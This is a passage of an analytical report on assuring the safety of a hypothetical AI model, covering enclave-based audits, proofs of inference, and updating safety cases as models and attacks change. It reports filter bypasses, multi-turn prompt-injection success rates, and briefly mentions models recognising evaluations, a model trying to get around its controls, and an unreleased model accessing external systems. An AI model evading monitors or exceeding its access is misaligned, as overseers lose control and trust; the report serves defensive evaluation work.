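The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used an enclave in the summer of 2026 to evaluate one of Google's models. AVERI is a non-profit that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched in January to promote outside audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The pilot dealt with confidentiality. An evaluator who tests a model through its developer's API has to send the developer her questions, which might end up in the next model's training data. The developer could instead hand over the weights, but Trask and colleagues, who include AVERI staff, know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

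The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that was a year old. The questions covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. They came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. The enclave was a Google Cloud machine with one NVIDIA H100, a chip for running AI models. It ran PySyft, which is software from the non-profit OpenMined. PySyft lets each side submit its material and approve the other's code. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second evaluation with its own questions.

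According to MINT Research's summary of AVERI's report on the pilot, only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. It gave Google a confidential report, published no score, and took no payment. The public therefore learned that the method works, but not how safe the model is. The pilot is still a clear advance on a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, which used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset.

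The pilot's guarantees were weaker than the design calls for. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but Trask and colleagues explain that some of Google's code remained proprietary, so AVERI couldn't inspect or allowlist all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because the build uses private keys, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. The pilot therefore seems to protect well against accidental leaks into training data, but auditors would still have to trust Google not to cheat.

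The pilot also did not settle anything like C3, because none of the seven steps in Trask and colleagues' procedure compares the weights in the enclave with the weights Google uses to serve its customers. An auditor could add that comparison by using an identity hash.

Trask and colleagues give an overhead of less than 5%, but that figure comes from NVIDIA, which makes the chip, and was not measured in the pilot. They found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacle. Model size is another obstacle. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs at least 13 chips like the pilot's, which had 80 gigabytes of memory, and extending the method to many connected machines is still future work.

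### Attestable audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that connects the test to deployment. The auditor and the developer load the test and the model into an enclave. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. The statement goes into a public log. Later, the developer serves the model from another enclave, which compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the audited model and its score. For M, the developer would have to run the filter in the enclave too.

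Researchers at the University of Cambridge built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which had no GPU, the type of chip that normally runs language models. They ran an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, compressed to fit in memory, on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks.

| Measurement | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Ordinary GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
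| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues say the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as a GPU. But the second ratio compares the two machines without enclaves. On their own figures, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. If M were this small and each of the 1,000 attempts took 500 tokens, the test would take about three days and cost $29 in the enclave, compared with 41 minutes and 60 cents on the GPU. An auditor could accept that for one test, but no developer could serve customers at that speed. Schnabl and colleagues expect that using GPUs with enclave support could cut the overhead to about five times. That is still far more than NVIDIA's 5%, and neither figure comes from a measured audit.

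The accuracy row shows that compression lowers the score by 7.5 percentage points, so an audit of the compressed model doesn't fully apply to the original. The system can attest that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two are equally safe. The developer would have to serve the compressed model or add a claim that the difference doesn't matter.

An enclave in this design also outputs only a single overall result. This protects the test data, but an auditor couldn't use that result to investigate D1, the doubt about reworded attacks. Tang's requirement of complete transcripts is better for this, and the enclave could encrypt the transcripts so that only the auditor can read them.

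Enclaves have had security flaws, some of which let attackers read protected data. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that a reader can choose which attestation to trust. But a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then expose the model and the test.

### Escrow and cryptographic proofs

Under Tang's third step, the developer could publish the escrowed copy once public models are at least as capable in every risk area the developer tracks. Anyone could then check the copy's hash and replay the transcripts. This gives the developer a reason to be honest when it releases the model, but it can't prevent harm in the meantime, and the company might no longer exist when disclosure is due. For M, the copy would have to include the filter. Attackers could then practise on the filter in private, so the developer would have to stop using it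 before publishing the copy.

A zero-knowledge proof could let an auditor verify some outputs before the developer discloses the model's weights. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash, and then proves, without revealing the weights, that they produced a given output. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) explains that without the commitment, such a proof shows only that some hidden weights fit the output, and these may not be the audited model's weights.

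These proofs are too slow for large models. *DiFR* cites one system that needs 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion parameters. For another system, zkLLM, it reports an estimate that a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 23 days for the commitments and 18 days for the proofs. The 23 days may be too pessimistic, since a developer might need to commit to its weights only once, but 18 days is still far too long. NanoZK's measured proofs cover only small blocks of a model, and its figures for GPT-2, a model from 2019, are projections.

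*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) offers a faster method with a weaker guarantee. In its tests with a seven-billion-parameter model, zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a 183-kilobyte proof, while the new method committed to the whole calculation in about 6 milliseconds. The new method's proofs are larger, at 1.7 megabytes or more, and it replaces zkLLM's cryptographic assumptions with ones that need experimental evidence. Proofs might become practical for filters first, because a filter can be much smaller than the model it protects. That would suit M, where C1 depends on the filter.

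### The right system and the wrong test

If M's developer did all of this, and the auditor could be certain that the testers attacked exactly the system that customers use, C3 would be true. But A1 would have no more support than before, because the seven methods can show that someone ran a test on this system but not that it was the right test. An enclave, for example, runs a beginner's attacks the same way it runs an expert's. D1 would also remain open until someone compared the attempts, and so would D2, the finding that a persistent attacker will probably succeed.

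In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results vary more as a test widens from a model to a system and then to several agents. Evaluators still have reason to test whole systems, since customers never use the weights on their own. UK AISI points to guidance on such testing from its Singaporean counterpart.

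M's auditor should insist on the full identity record, signed results and numbered test runs, which together cost very little. An enclave is worth the trouble if her questions have to stay secret, or if she has reason to think the developer would falsify a record. Otherwise, the developer would probably do more good by spending the enclave money on more skilled testers, because A1 is a much bigger doubt about M than C3.

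## Updating the argument when the model changes

Suppose that in January 2027 M's developer trains M 1.0 further on programming tasks, lets it accept four times as much text in one request, and calls the result M 1.1. The filter stays the same. The new identity hash doesn't match the old one, so C3, the claim that the tested system is the deployed one, fails at once, and the release check blocks the release. But the check doesn't show which other parts of the safety case still hold. To find out, someone has to do a change impact analysis, which means working out which claims and evidence the change puts in doubt.

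In 2024, Buhl and colleagues wrote that when and how developers should update safety cases after deployment was one of the open research questions for frontier AI. Engineers in older industries already had a procedure for this, and much of it applies to AI.

### Changes that matter

| Change | What it puts in doubt in M's case |
|---|---|
| New weights, from training a new model | Every result that depends on how M behaves |
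| Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model | Whether M still refuses harmful requests, and which ones it can now help with |
| New tools, such as a web browser | C0, because M might carry out part of an attack instead of describing it |
| Longer context | C1, because an attacker can bury a harmful request in a long document |
| A changed filter | C1, and also C2 if the new filter takes longer to repair |
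| Wider access | A1, because the new users may include more skilled attackers |

Wider access is the easiest of these changes to miss. If the developer opens M to anyone who pays, no files change and every hash still matches, so a person has to report the wider access.

People's behaviour can also change while the system stays the same. Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* gives the example of a buzzer in British trains that warns drivers when they pass a signal at danger. The safety case assumes that drivers act on the warning. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking, and the argument then relies on a false assumption.

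### The update procedure

Kelly and McDermid worked at York and based their list of problems partly on discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce. They divide an update into a damage phase, in which engineers find out what a change has undermined, and a recovery phase, in which they repair the argument. They wrote for GSN diagrams, but their method also works for a safety case with two versions:

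1. **Record the change.** Write down what changed, when, and who decided it.
2. **Mark the evidence that the change directly affects.** A program can find every test whose version fields name the changed part.
3. **Follow the links upward.** Each claim that relies on marked evidence is in doubt, and so is each claim that relies on that claim. A changed assumption also affects everything below the claim it is attached to.
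4. **Decide what to re-test.** The program lists everything that the change might affect, and an engineer decides which effects are real.
5. **Review the reasoning.** Start at the highest damaged claim and work down. The developer can weaken a claim, restrict the conditions under which it applies, or find new evidence. Any repair is also a change, so it goes back to step 1.
6. **Approve both versions together.** The executive signs the new text, and the release check switches to the new data at the same moment.

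Step 4 needs the most judgement. Kelly and McDermid's software was designed to flag too much rather than too little, and left the engineer to dismiss false alarms. They recommend recording the reason for each decision that a change has no effect. This is good advice, because a wrong decision leaves an outdated test in place, and without a note the next auditor can't tell whether anyone considered the change's effect.

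They also say that leaving a safety margin or supporting a claim with different kinds of evidence makes an argument more resistant to change. In their example, a nuclear reactor's control system has to respond within 5 seconds. Code analysis gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. When someone finds a flaw in the analysis software, the tests still support the claim by a wide margin. C1 has neither protection, because only one test supports it, with a margin of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

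### From M 1.0 to M 1.1

D2 was the auditor's finding that a persistent attacker will probably get a request past the filter. Suppose she had accepted the developer's response, which was to show that M refuses 90% of the harmful requests that get through and to start suspending accounts after five attempts. C0 therefore had support until M 1.1 was introduced.

| Part | Status for M 1.1 | Reason | What to do |
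|---|---|---|---|
| C3 and E3, the hash | False | The files differ | Record a new hash for the system that the testers attack |
| C1 and E1, the 1,000 attempts | Stale | The testers attacked M 1.0 | Run a new test |
| A1, the testers' skill | In doubt | They may have no practice with very long requests | Ask them, and hire others if necessary |
| C2 and E2, the drill | May still hold | The team and the filter are the same | Confirm that repairs still follow the same steps |
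| The answer to D2 | Stale | Fine-tuning may have weakened M's refusals | Measure the refusals again |
| C0 | Unsupported | It needs all of the above | Wait for the results |

The text of C1 refers to M 1.0, so the claim about M 1.1 needs a new identifier. C1 stays in the file as a record of what the developer showed about M 1.0.

The old test of 1,000 requests didn't include two kinds of harmful request that matter for M 1.1. M 1.1 is a better programmer than M 1.0, so some requests that were harmless because M 1.0 couldn't fulfil them are now harmful. Attackers can also now hide a request in a document four times as long. Replaying the old log would reveal nothing new about the filter, which hasn't changed and will still block the same 996 requests.

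The developer could reuse the old result for the requests it still represents. Suppose 80% of the harmful requests to M 1.1 resemble the old ones and 20% are of the new kinds. The upper bound on the old kinds' failure rate is 0.91%, so the overall rate stays below 1% if the rate x for the new kinds satisfies

0.8 × 0.91% + 0.2 × x ≤ 1%, so x ≤ 1.36%

About 220 independent attempts of the new kinds, all blocked, would show this. However, the conclusion combines two 95% bounds, so its guaranteed confidence is only 90%. The 80% is also a guess. A full new test would be easier to defend.

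The refusals could matter even more than the filter. If M 1.1 refuses only half of what gets through, an attacker who spreads 500 independent attempts over many accounts has about a 63% chance of at least one success, compared with 18% for M 1.0. A developer who looked only at the filter would miss this.

### Safety cases that update continuously

Kelly and McDermid already wanted the safety case to be a "living argument", but their procedure starts only when a person notices a change. Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed a more active kind of safety case for aviation. Habli, in *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, a set of slides based on that paper, describes a repeating cycle:

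- identify the main uncertainties in the argument, and the measurements that would reveal them;
- monitor those measurements while the system is in use;
- analyse the data and update the confidence in each claim;
- respond by changing the system, the argument or both.

Habli gives two example rules. In the first, software removes the branches that depend on an assumed air traffic density if traffic becomes denser than that. In the second, software gives an engineer an urgent task to inspect the evidence if confidence in a claim falls below a threshold. The urgent task seems better for M, because an engineer repairing a branch needs to see the old reasoning.

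Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, say their earlier work was the first to suggest that monitoring should lead to changes in the argument. They now divide a safety case into a static part, which includes the arguments, and a dynamic part of measurements and indicators. An indicator combines a measurement, a threshold and an amount of use. In their example of an aircraft that taxis by itself, one indicator limits departures from the side of the runway to one in a million taxi operations. If 10% of operations are on a wet runway at dusk, the limit for those conditions is one in 100,000.

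Denney and Pai want indicators to reveal what they call practical drift, in which staff relax a safeguard slightly to save time, nothing bad happens, and they relax it again. The system looks as safe as before while the risk rises. An AI developer could drift in the same way if, each time customers complained, it raised the score at which its filter blocks a request.

*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarises the traditional view that if a safety argument has to be updated after the system enters service, it was invalid to begin with. That view makes sense for a bridge, but much less for a model whose developer intends to replace it within months.

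Monitoring may be harder for M than for aircraft, because everyone notices when an aircraft leaves the runway, but a harmful request that gets past the filter looks like any other request in the log. M's developer would need a second way to find such requests, such as having people read a random sample of conversations. Diemert's doctoral dissertation, *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases* (2026), addresses how much confidence a changing case deserves, which is still an open question.

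### The Composable Assurance Framework

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) applies the idea to the automated pipelines that AI teams use to build, test and release models. Its Composable Assurance Framework stores each safety result as a Formal Safety Assertion, which is structured data with six fields, not a logical formula as the name might suggest.

| Field | What it holds | Zhao's example, an image classifier | How C1 might look |
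|---|---|---|---|
| Property ID | A fixed name for the property | `Robustness.Adv.L2` | `Filter.BlockRate` |
| Description | The claim in plain language | Robustness against a type of adversarial attack | The filter blocks harmful requests |
| Metric | How someone measured it | Accuracy under a standard attack program | Share of test attempts blocked |
| Value | The result | 0.85 | 0.996 |
| Evidence | A hash of the tested item, and the location of the log | A hash of the model and a link to a log file | Hashes of the filter and M 1.0, and `attempts.csv` |
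| Context | The conditions of the test | The model type, dataset and software version | Filter 3.2, November 2026 |

An author could put A1 under "context", but the format has no field for a defeater such as D1, the doubt about reworded attacks.

Three kinds of rule connect the assertions. A **propagation** rule calculates what happens to a property when one item turns into another. For example, a yes-or-no check may show that a dataset contains no personal information. Once a model has trained on that data, the developer needs to know how well the model resists attacks that reveal what it has memorised. Zhao's rule therefore replaces the yes-or-no result with a score between 0 and 1, which must come from a new test.

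An **aggregation** rule combines results for several parts. If two models vote on each answer and their robustness scores are 0.8 and 0.6, Zhao suggests giving the pair the lower score, 0.6.

A **dependency** rule makes one property conditional on others. In Zhao's example, a chatbot counts as truthful only if someone has verified that its documents are accurate and that it finds the right ones. The release policy can then refer to truthfulness without listing these checks. Under the formula, both checks are necessary, but passing them doesn't establish truthfulness, because a chatbot can find an accurate document and still invent an answer.

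When something changes, software marks it, follows the links to everything that depends on it, and recalculates only those assertions. It keeps the stored results for the other branches. Zhao argues that calculation time grows in proportion to the number of assertions and links, so even a full check of a few thousand would take seconds. This estimate is plausible, but it covers only the calculations. If M's weights change, software can find the affected claims in a moment, but testers may still need weeks to attack the new model.

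### The chatbot study

Zhao illustrates the framework with a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. It starts with 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate. The team then adds 2,000 from a less reliable source, which are 80% accurate. The pipeline calculates the accuracy of the combined collection as a weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

Next, the team trains the part that finds documents. Software checks the training log to confirm that the error on held-out data stayed below 0.05 for the last ten passes. The framework accepts performance results for the model only with this confirmation, so a good score is not enough if the training run failed.

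After release, a monitoring service checks a sample of 1,000 live answers for factual errors. The error rate is 2% at first and 5% several weeks later. The policy requires it to stay below 3%, so the on-call engineers get an alert. The policy also calls for a rollback if the rate exceeds 4%, so the pipeline restores the previous version of the chatbot.

The rollback may not help. Zhao suggests that errors rose because people had begun asking about topics that the documents don't cover well, and the previous version probably covers them no better. A rollback works best when the new version caused the problem. If M 1.1 turned out to be dangerous, M's developer could sensibly go back to M 1.0 because it has a safety case, provided that nothing else in that safety case has expired.

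The 3% limit can also cause false alarms. If the true error rate is still 2%, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 2% chance of containing 30 errors or more. With daily samples, the engineers would get a false alarm about every seven weeks, and like the train drivers, they might start to ignore the alarms.

### Does the combined result hold?

The figure of 0.92 was calculated from the two original figures, and nobody tested the combined collection. It is correct for the documents as a whole if both original figures are correct. But users don't pick documents at random. If 60% of their questions lead to the new documents, what the chatbot finds is 86% accurate on average.

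The rule for voting models is less safe than it looks. Zhao calls taking the lowest score conservative, but a group can be weaker than its weakest member. Suppose three models face five attacks, and the majority decides:

| Attack | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails | Fails | Resists | Fails |
| 2 | Fails | Resists | Fails | Fails |
| 3 | Resists | Fails | Fails | Fails |
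| 4 | Resists | Resists | Resists | Resists |
| 5 | Resists | Resists | Resists | Resists |

Each model resists three of the five attacks, so the rule gives the group 60%, but the group actually resists only 40%. For layers of defence, the same rule can be too pessimistic. If M's filter stops 99% of harmful requests and M refuses at least some of the rest, the two together stop more than 99%, even if M alone would refuse only 90%.

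The framework allows other rules, so a developer could choose a better one for each case, but Zhao offers no general method for showing that a rule is right. In the safety case for M, the rule would be another claim, with its own evidence and defeaters.

Zhao presents the chatbot as a proof of concept that aims for depth rather than breadth. The study covers one system, with rules and thresholds that Zhao selected, and doesn't compare the method with any other. According to the abstract, the prototype blocks releases that break the policy, but none of the stages in the study includes a blocked release. The study shows that the parts can fit together, which is useful to someone designing such a pipeline, but it provides no evidence that the pipeline makes a system safer.

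Zhao proposes an Expert-Signed Attestation for properties that have no simple measure, such as whether a model's values are acceptable. An expert reviews the property and digitally signs a judgement. The policy can then require both a test score and a signature before release. When results conflict, the policy can use the worst result or refer the question to a person.

This remedy would suit A1. Someone who has investigated real attacks could review the testers' records and sign a statement about their skill. The signature should expire when M changes, because an expert who judged the testers good enough for M 1.0 has not judged their skill with long documents. A later auditor could also use the signature to identify the expert and ask for reasons.

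### What goes wrong in practice

Software can follow only recorded links. Kelly and McDermid warn that one piece of evidence may depend on another without the argument showing it. Suppose M's testers used a program that relied on M 1.0 to decide which of their attempts had succeeded. If E1 doesn't mention this, the software won't mark E1 as in doubt when the program changes. One way to find missing links is to ask the people who ran a test what they used and compare their answers with the file.

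Re-testing may also take longer than the time between releases. If testing and review take six weeks and a new version comes out every month, a developer that releases first and tests afterwards will never have a current safety case. With two teams testing alternate versions, each version could be tested before release. It would wait six weeks, but a new one could still come out every month. Outside reviews can fall behind in the same way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March, so its findings can't cover models the companies finished later.

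Even when the tests are current, the safeguards around a new model may still be designed for the old one. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed this hazard in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. The team, which includes researchers from the University of Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI, used three methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. These methods are meant to find accidents in which every part works as intended but the parts interact badly. The team applied them to an AI agent that writes code inside a composite frontier AI company based on public documents.

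One of their eight hazards is that the safeguards don't match what the deployed model can do. To prevent this, they require the safeguards to match or exceed the model's capabilities "at all times". Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* describes how a company could break this requirement without noticing. A new model behaves differently from the moment it goes live, but the monitor's rules are still based on the old model's behaviour until someone updates them. The system prompt may also stay the same after an upgrade. Staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and exceptions to permissions accumulate. This is a good example of practical drift, because each decision seems sensible at the time.

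Carlucci and colleagues also found that the public documents name a role that can approve temporary use of a model before its audit is complete, but no role that can withdraw it. The documents also don't say who keeps the access policy up to date. The researchers acknowledge that a company may have assigned these jobs privately. The safety case for M should name who can approve M 1.1 for use and who can withdraw it.

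Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so their analysis shows how such failures could happen but not how often they do. They also say that other analysts could reasonably identify different hazards. Help Net Security points out that one of the methods assumes variations come from people doing their best under pressure, so it would work badly if the model were trying to get around its controls. Carlucci and colleagues propose publishing summary indicators and giving the full operational data to a designated auditor. The age of each monitoring rule compared with the age of the model would be a good first indicator because it takes almost no effort to collect.

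The last difficulty is that engineers can update the data without updating the prose. After the new test, an engineer enters the results for M 1.1, and every automatic check passes. But the signed document still contains a paragraph stating that M can't read a request longer than 50 pages, which was true only of M 1.0. Kelly and McDermid recommend labelling each claim in the diagram with the section of the document that expresses it. A program can then list every section that nobody has reviewed since its claim changed. Zhao's framework could make the problem worse, because its rules calculate new values automatically but don't rewrite the descriptions.

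### When developers have promised to update

Developers' safety policies typically call for evaluations during training and before and after deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI's May 2026 framework is more specific about when a written assessment needs revision.

| Event | What OpenAI commits to |
|---|---|
| It has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting a model's risks | Complete a risk assessment, then update the model report as appropriate |
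| Six months pass | Decide whether the reports on its most capable models need an update |
| It releases an updated model, or the risk may have materially changed | It may run lighter tests to see whether it needs more safeguards or a new report |
| Twelve months pass | Reassess the framework itself |

OpenAI gives three examples for the first row: further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident. This rule covers models subject to the EU's AI Act. M 1.1 could meet the first example because its developer trained it further on programming, and a new web browser could meet the second. The six-monthly decision is a backstop for changes nobody noticed.

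These commitments may already be changing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing.

The word "materially" leaves the decision to the developer, who is under pressure to release the model. C1's expiry condition is stricter because the claim lapses after any change to the model or the filter, however small it seems. The developer can still argue that a change had no effect, but it has to do so in writing, where the auditor can read its reasons.

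## Updating the argument when attacks change

A claim in a safety case can become false while the system stays exactly the same. Suppose that in December 2026, a month before the developer trains M 1.1, an outside researcher reports a new way to get harmful requests past M 1.0's filter. The developer's testers try it 1,000 times, and 30 requests get through. C1, the claim that the filter blocks at least 99% of harmful requests, is false. A1, the assumption that the testers were as skilled as real attackers, was wrong too, because they had missed this method in November. But every automatic check still passes:

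| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identity hash | Pass | The developer has changed no file |
| Expiry | Pass | C1 lasts until 30 June 2027 unless the model or the filter changes |
| Evidence | Pass | E1, the November log, still contains 1,000 attempts and 4 failures |
| Logic | Pass | C1 follows from E1 and A1, and the tool takes A1 as given |

E1 is still an accurate record, but only of the attacks the testers thought of. Any prediction from test results assumes that the future will resemble the past, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Aircraft engineers can often defend that assumption because the forces on a wing aren't chosen to exploit its weak points. The assumption is harder to defend for M, because attackers look for its weak points and tell each other what works.

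Bad luck can't explain the 30 failures, because the one-sided 95% lower bound on the method's success rate is about 2.2%. The developer might still object that C1 is an average over all harmful requests. If only a tenth of them used the new method, the overall failure rate would be

0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.66%

and C1 would be true. The average passes 1% once about 23% of harmful requests use the method. But attackers can choose their method, and most will choose one that works. The next version of C1 should therefore set a limit for the worst known method instead of for the average.

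The top claim, C0, also loses most of its support. Someone who spreads 500 attempts over 100 accounts now has a 78% chance of at least one success, up from 18%, even if M still refuses 90% of what gets past the filter.

Old results can also lose value when people learn something new about the tests. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report warns that models may recognise evaluations more often than researchers believe. If someone discovered this about M, the developer would have to trust E1 less, even though neither M nor the log had changed.

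### How long safeguards withstand experts

Evaluators often measure a safeguard by how long experts need to get past it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's testers needed 10 minutes to find an attack that worked on a wide range of biological misuse requests in the first system, and over 7 hours in the second. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI had needed about 6 hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The two longer times are for different systems and subjects, so they don't form a trend.

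Despite the improvement from minutes to hours, AISI had found a general attack on every system it had tested. Some recent systems failed against basic, widely available methods, and subjects other than biology were often much easier to attack. Capability and resistance to attack were only weakly correlated (R² = 0.097), so M's developer can't assume that M 1.1 will be safer just because it is more capable.

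A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break may last longer or shorter than that in use. AISI expects a novice would need far longer, and some of the answers it obtained might be wrong or too technical for a novice to use. However, the 10-minute result came from a weakness that was already public. Once someone publishes a working method, others can use it without repeating the expert's work. C0 is about untrained people, so it depends on how fast methods spread as well as on how hard they are to find.

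Given these figures, A1 could be better written as "Three outside specialists each spent 40 hours on filter 3.2 and found no general method." The developer can support that claim with evidence, and a reader can decide whether 120 hours is enough, whereas "The testers were as skilled as real attackers" is almost impossible to check. The developer would have to pay for its own test, because AISI doesn't name the two systems it compared.

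### Single prompts and whole conversations

A test can also become out of date when people change how they attack. Anthropic argued in a paper published on 13 November 2026 that single-prompt tests miss harm that develops over a conversation. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes a passage saying that a model that answers the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Anthropic recommends having another model play the user and react to each answer. The tested model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point, as Kumari explains in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

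Cisco, which sells network and security products, measured the difference in a study of 15 commercial models. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these attack success rates:

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
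| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 did better than Claude Opus 4.6 on single prompts but worse in conversations, so a buyer who saw only the single-prompt results could choose the wrong model. Cisco ran 1,456 conversations, an average of about 97 per model, which is too few to separate models with similar rates. But the gaps between the single-prompt and conversation results are much too large to be due to chance. With reasoning switched on, Grok's rate in conversations fell to 43.5%. Cisco found no public benchmark or model card that reported this kind of difference, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

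Cisco tested models without separate filters, so its results are more relevant to M's refusals than to C1. Suppose the developer measured M's 90% refusal rate with single prompts, and M refuses only 75% of the time in conversations. The chance of at least one success in 500 attempts would then be 39% instead of 18%, even without the new method.

Cisco proposes that people review a model by hand before deployment if its failure rates on the two kinds of test differ by more than 15 percentage points. Eight of the 15 models exceeded that threshold. The gap is a reasonable warning sign but a poor safety limit, because a model that fails 60% of the time on both kinds of test has no gap.

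Anthropic also warns against relying on refusal rates, because a model can score perfectly by refusing everything, including questions from people who need help. M's safety case has this weakness, since a filter that blocked every request would satisfy C1. The safety case needs another claim, such as "the filter blocks no more than 2% of harmless requests". Otherwise the developer could respond to the new method by blocking far more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

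### From a report to a closed defeater

1. Collect all reports in one place. They can come from a red team (people who attack the system for the developer), a bug bounty (a reward for outsiders who report weaknesses), monitoring, or an incident. Record when each report arrived, because the seven days that C2 allows for closing a gap start then.
2. Enter each report as a defeater against a named claim. A report that matches no claim may show that the argument is missing one.
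3. Judge how serious it is. The main questions are how much harm a success could cause, how much skill the method takes, and whether anyone is already using it.
4. Restrict the system, or withdraw it, while the defeater is open. The developer should decide in advance which level of severity leads to which restriction, so that nobody has to negotiate it during a busy week.
5. Repair the safeguard and test it again.
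6. Close the defeater by linking it to the new evidence, and keep the entry.

For M, step 2 might produce this entry, where E4 is the log of the 1,000 new attempts:

```json
{ "claims": [
    { "id": "D3", "status": "asserted", "owner": "Head of safeguards",
      "text": "A new method gets past filter 3.2 in 30 of 1,000 attempts",
      "source": "bug bounty", "received": "2026-12-09", "severity": "high",
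      "restriction": "Verified customers only",
      "evidence": "E4", "closedBy": null } ],
  "links": [
    { "id": "L6", "type": "inference", "counter": true, "from": "D3", "to": "C1" },
    { "id": "L7", "type": "inference", "counter": true, "from": "D3", "to": "A1" } ] }
```

D3 counts against C1 itself, unlike the auditor's finding D2. The logic check does not fail until someone marks A1 as `defeated`. Software can then follow the links to everything else that relied on A1.

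Outsiders can also attach doubts to particular claims, but they may have to reconstruct the argument first. In a post for Redwood Research, a reviewer reconstructed the argument that a model is unlikely to be misaligned and marked the doubtful parts in red. If the developer had published the argument with a permanent label on each claim, the reviewer could have started from the developer's own claims.

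If attackers send 200 requests a day with the new method, about 42 will get past the filter in the week that C2 allows for a repair, and M will answer about four of them. A developer who skips step 4 accepts that risk, and will be tempted to because the step is expensive and the repair is due so soon. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes an aircraft fleet much safer in the long run, even if the planes keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. The model supports repairing M, but it only weakly supports leaving M open to everyone in the meantime, because aircraft faults, unlike attacks, don't become more common when people hear about them.

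In step 5, the developer shouldn't test the repair with the 30 requests that got through. A filter retrained on them will probably block them but may still miss variations. The new test needs fresh attempts with the new method, a sample of the old attacks in case the repair weakened something else, and harmless requests. The pass mark for the new method can be the same as for E1, at most 4 successes in 1,000 independent attempts.

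### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a measurement chosen to show that a claim has become false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend indicators as a systematic way to watch for failures and the smaller problems that precede them. M's developer could use these:

| Claim | Indicator | Sign that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Share of new test requests that get through each week | Well above 1% |
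| C2 | Days from a report to a tested repair | More than 7 |
| C3 | Identities of the servers in use | Any mismatch |
| A1 | Methods from outsiders that the developer's testers had missed | Even one |

The alarm level for C1 involves a trade-off. Suppose the testers make 500 attempts a week, including attempts that use any newly reported methods. The filter's failure rate is 0.4%, and the developer wants to know quickly if it rises to 1.5%.

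| Failures that set off the alarm | False alarms per year at 0.4% | Chance of an alarm in any one week at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 7.4 | 94% |
| 6 or more | 0.9 | 76% |
| 8 or more | 0.06 | 48% |

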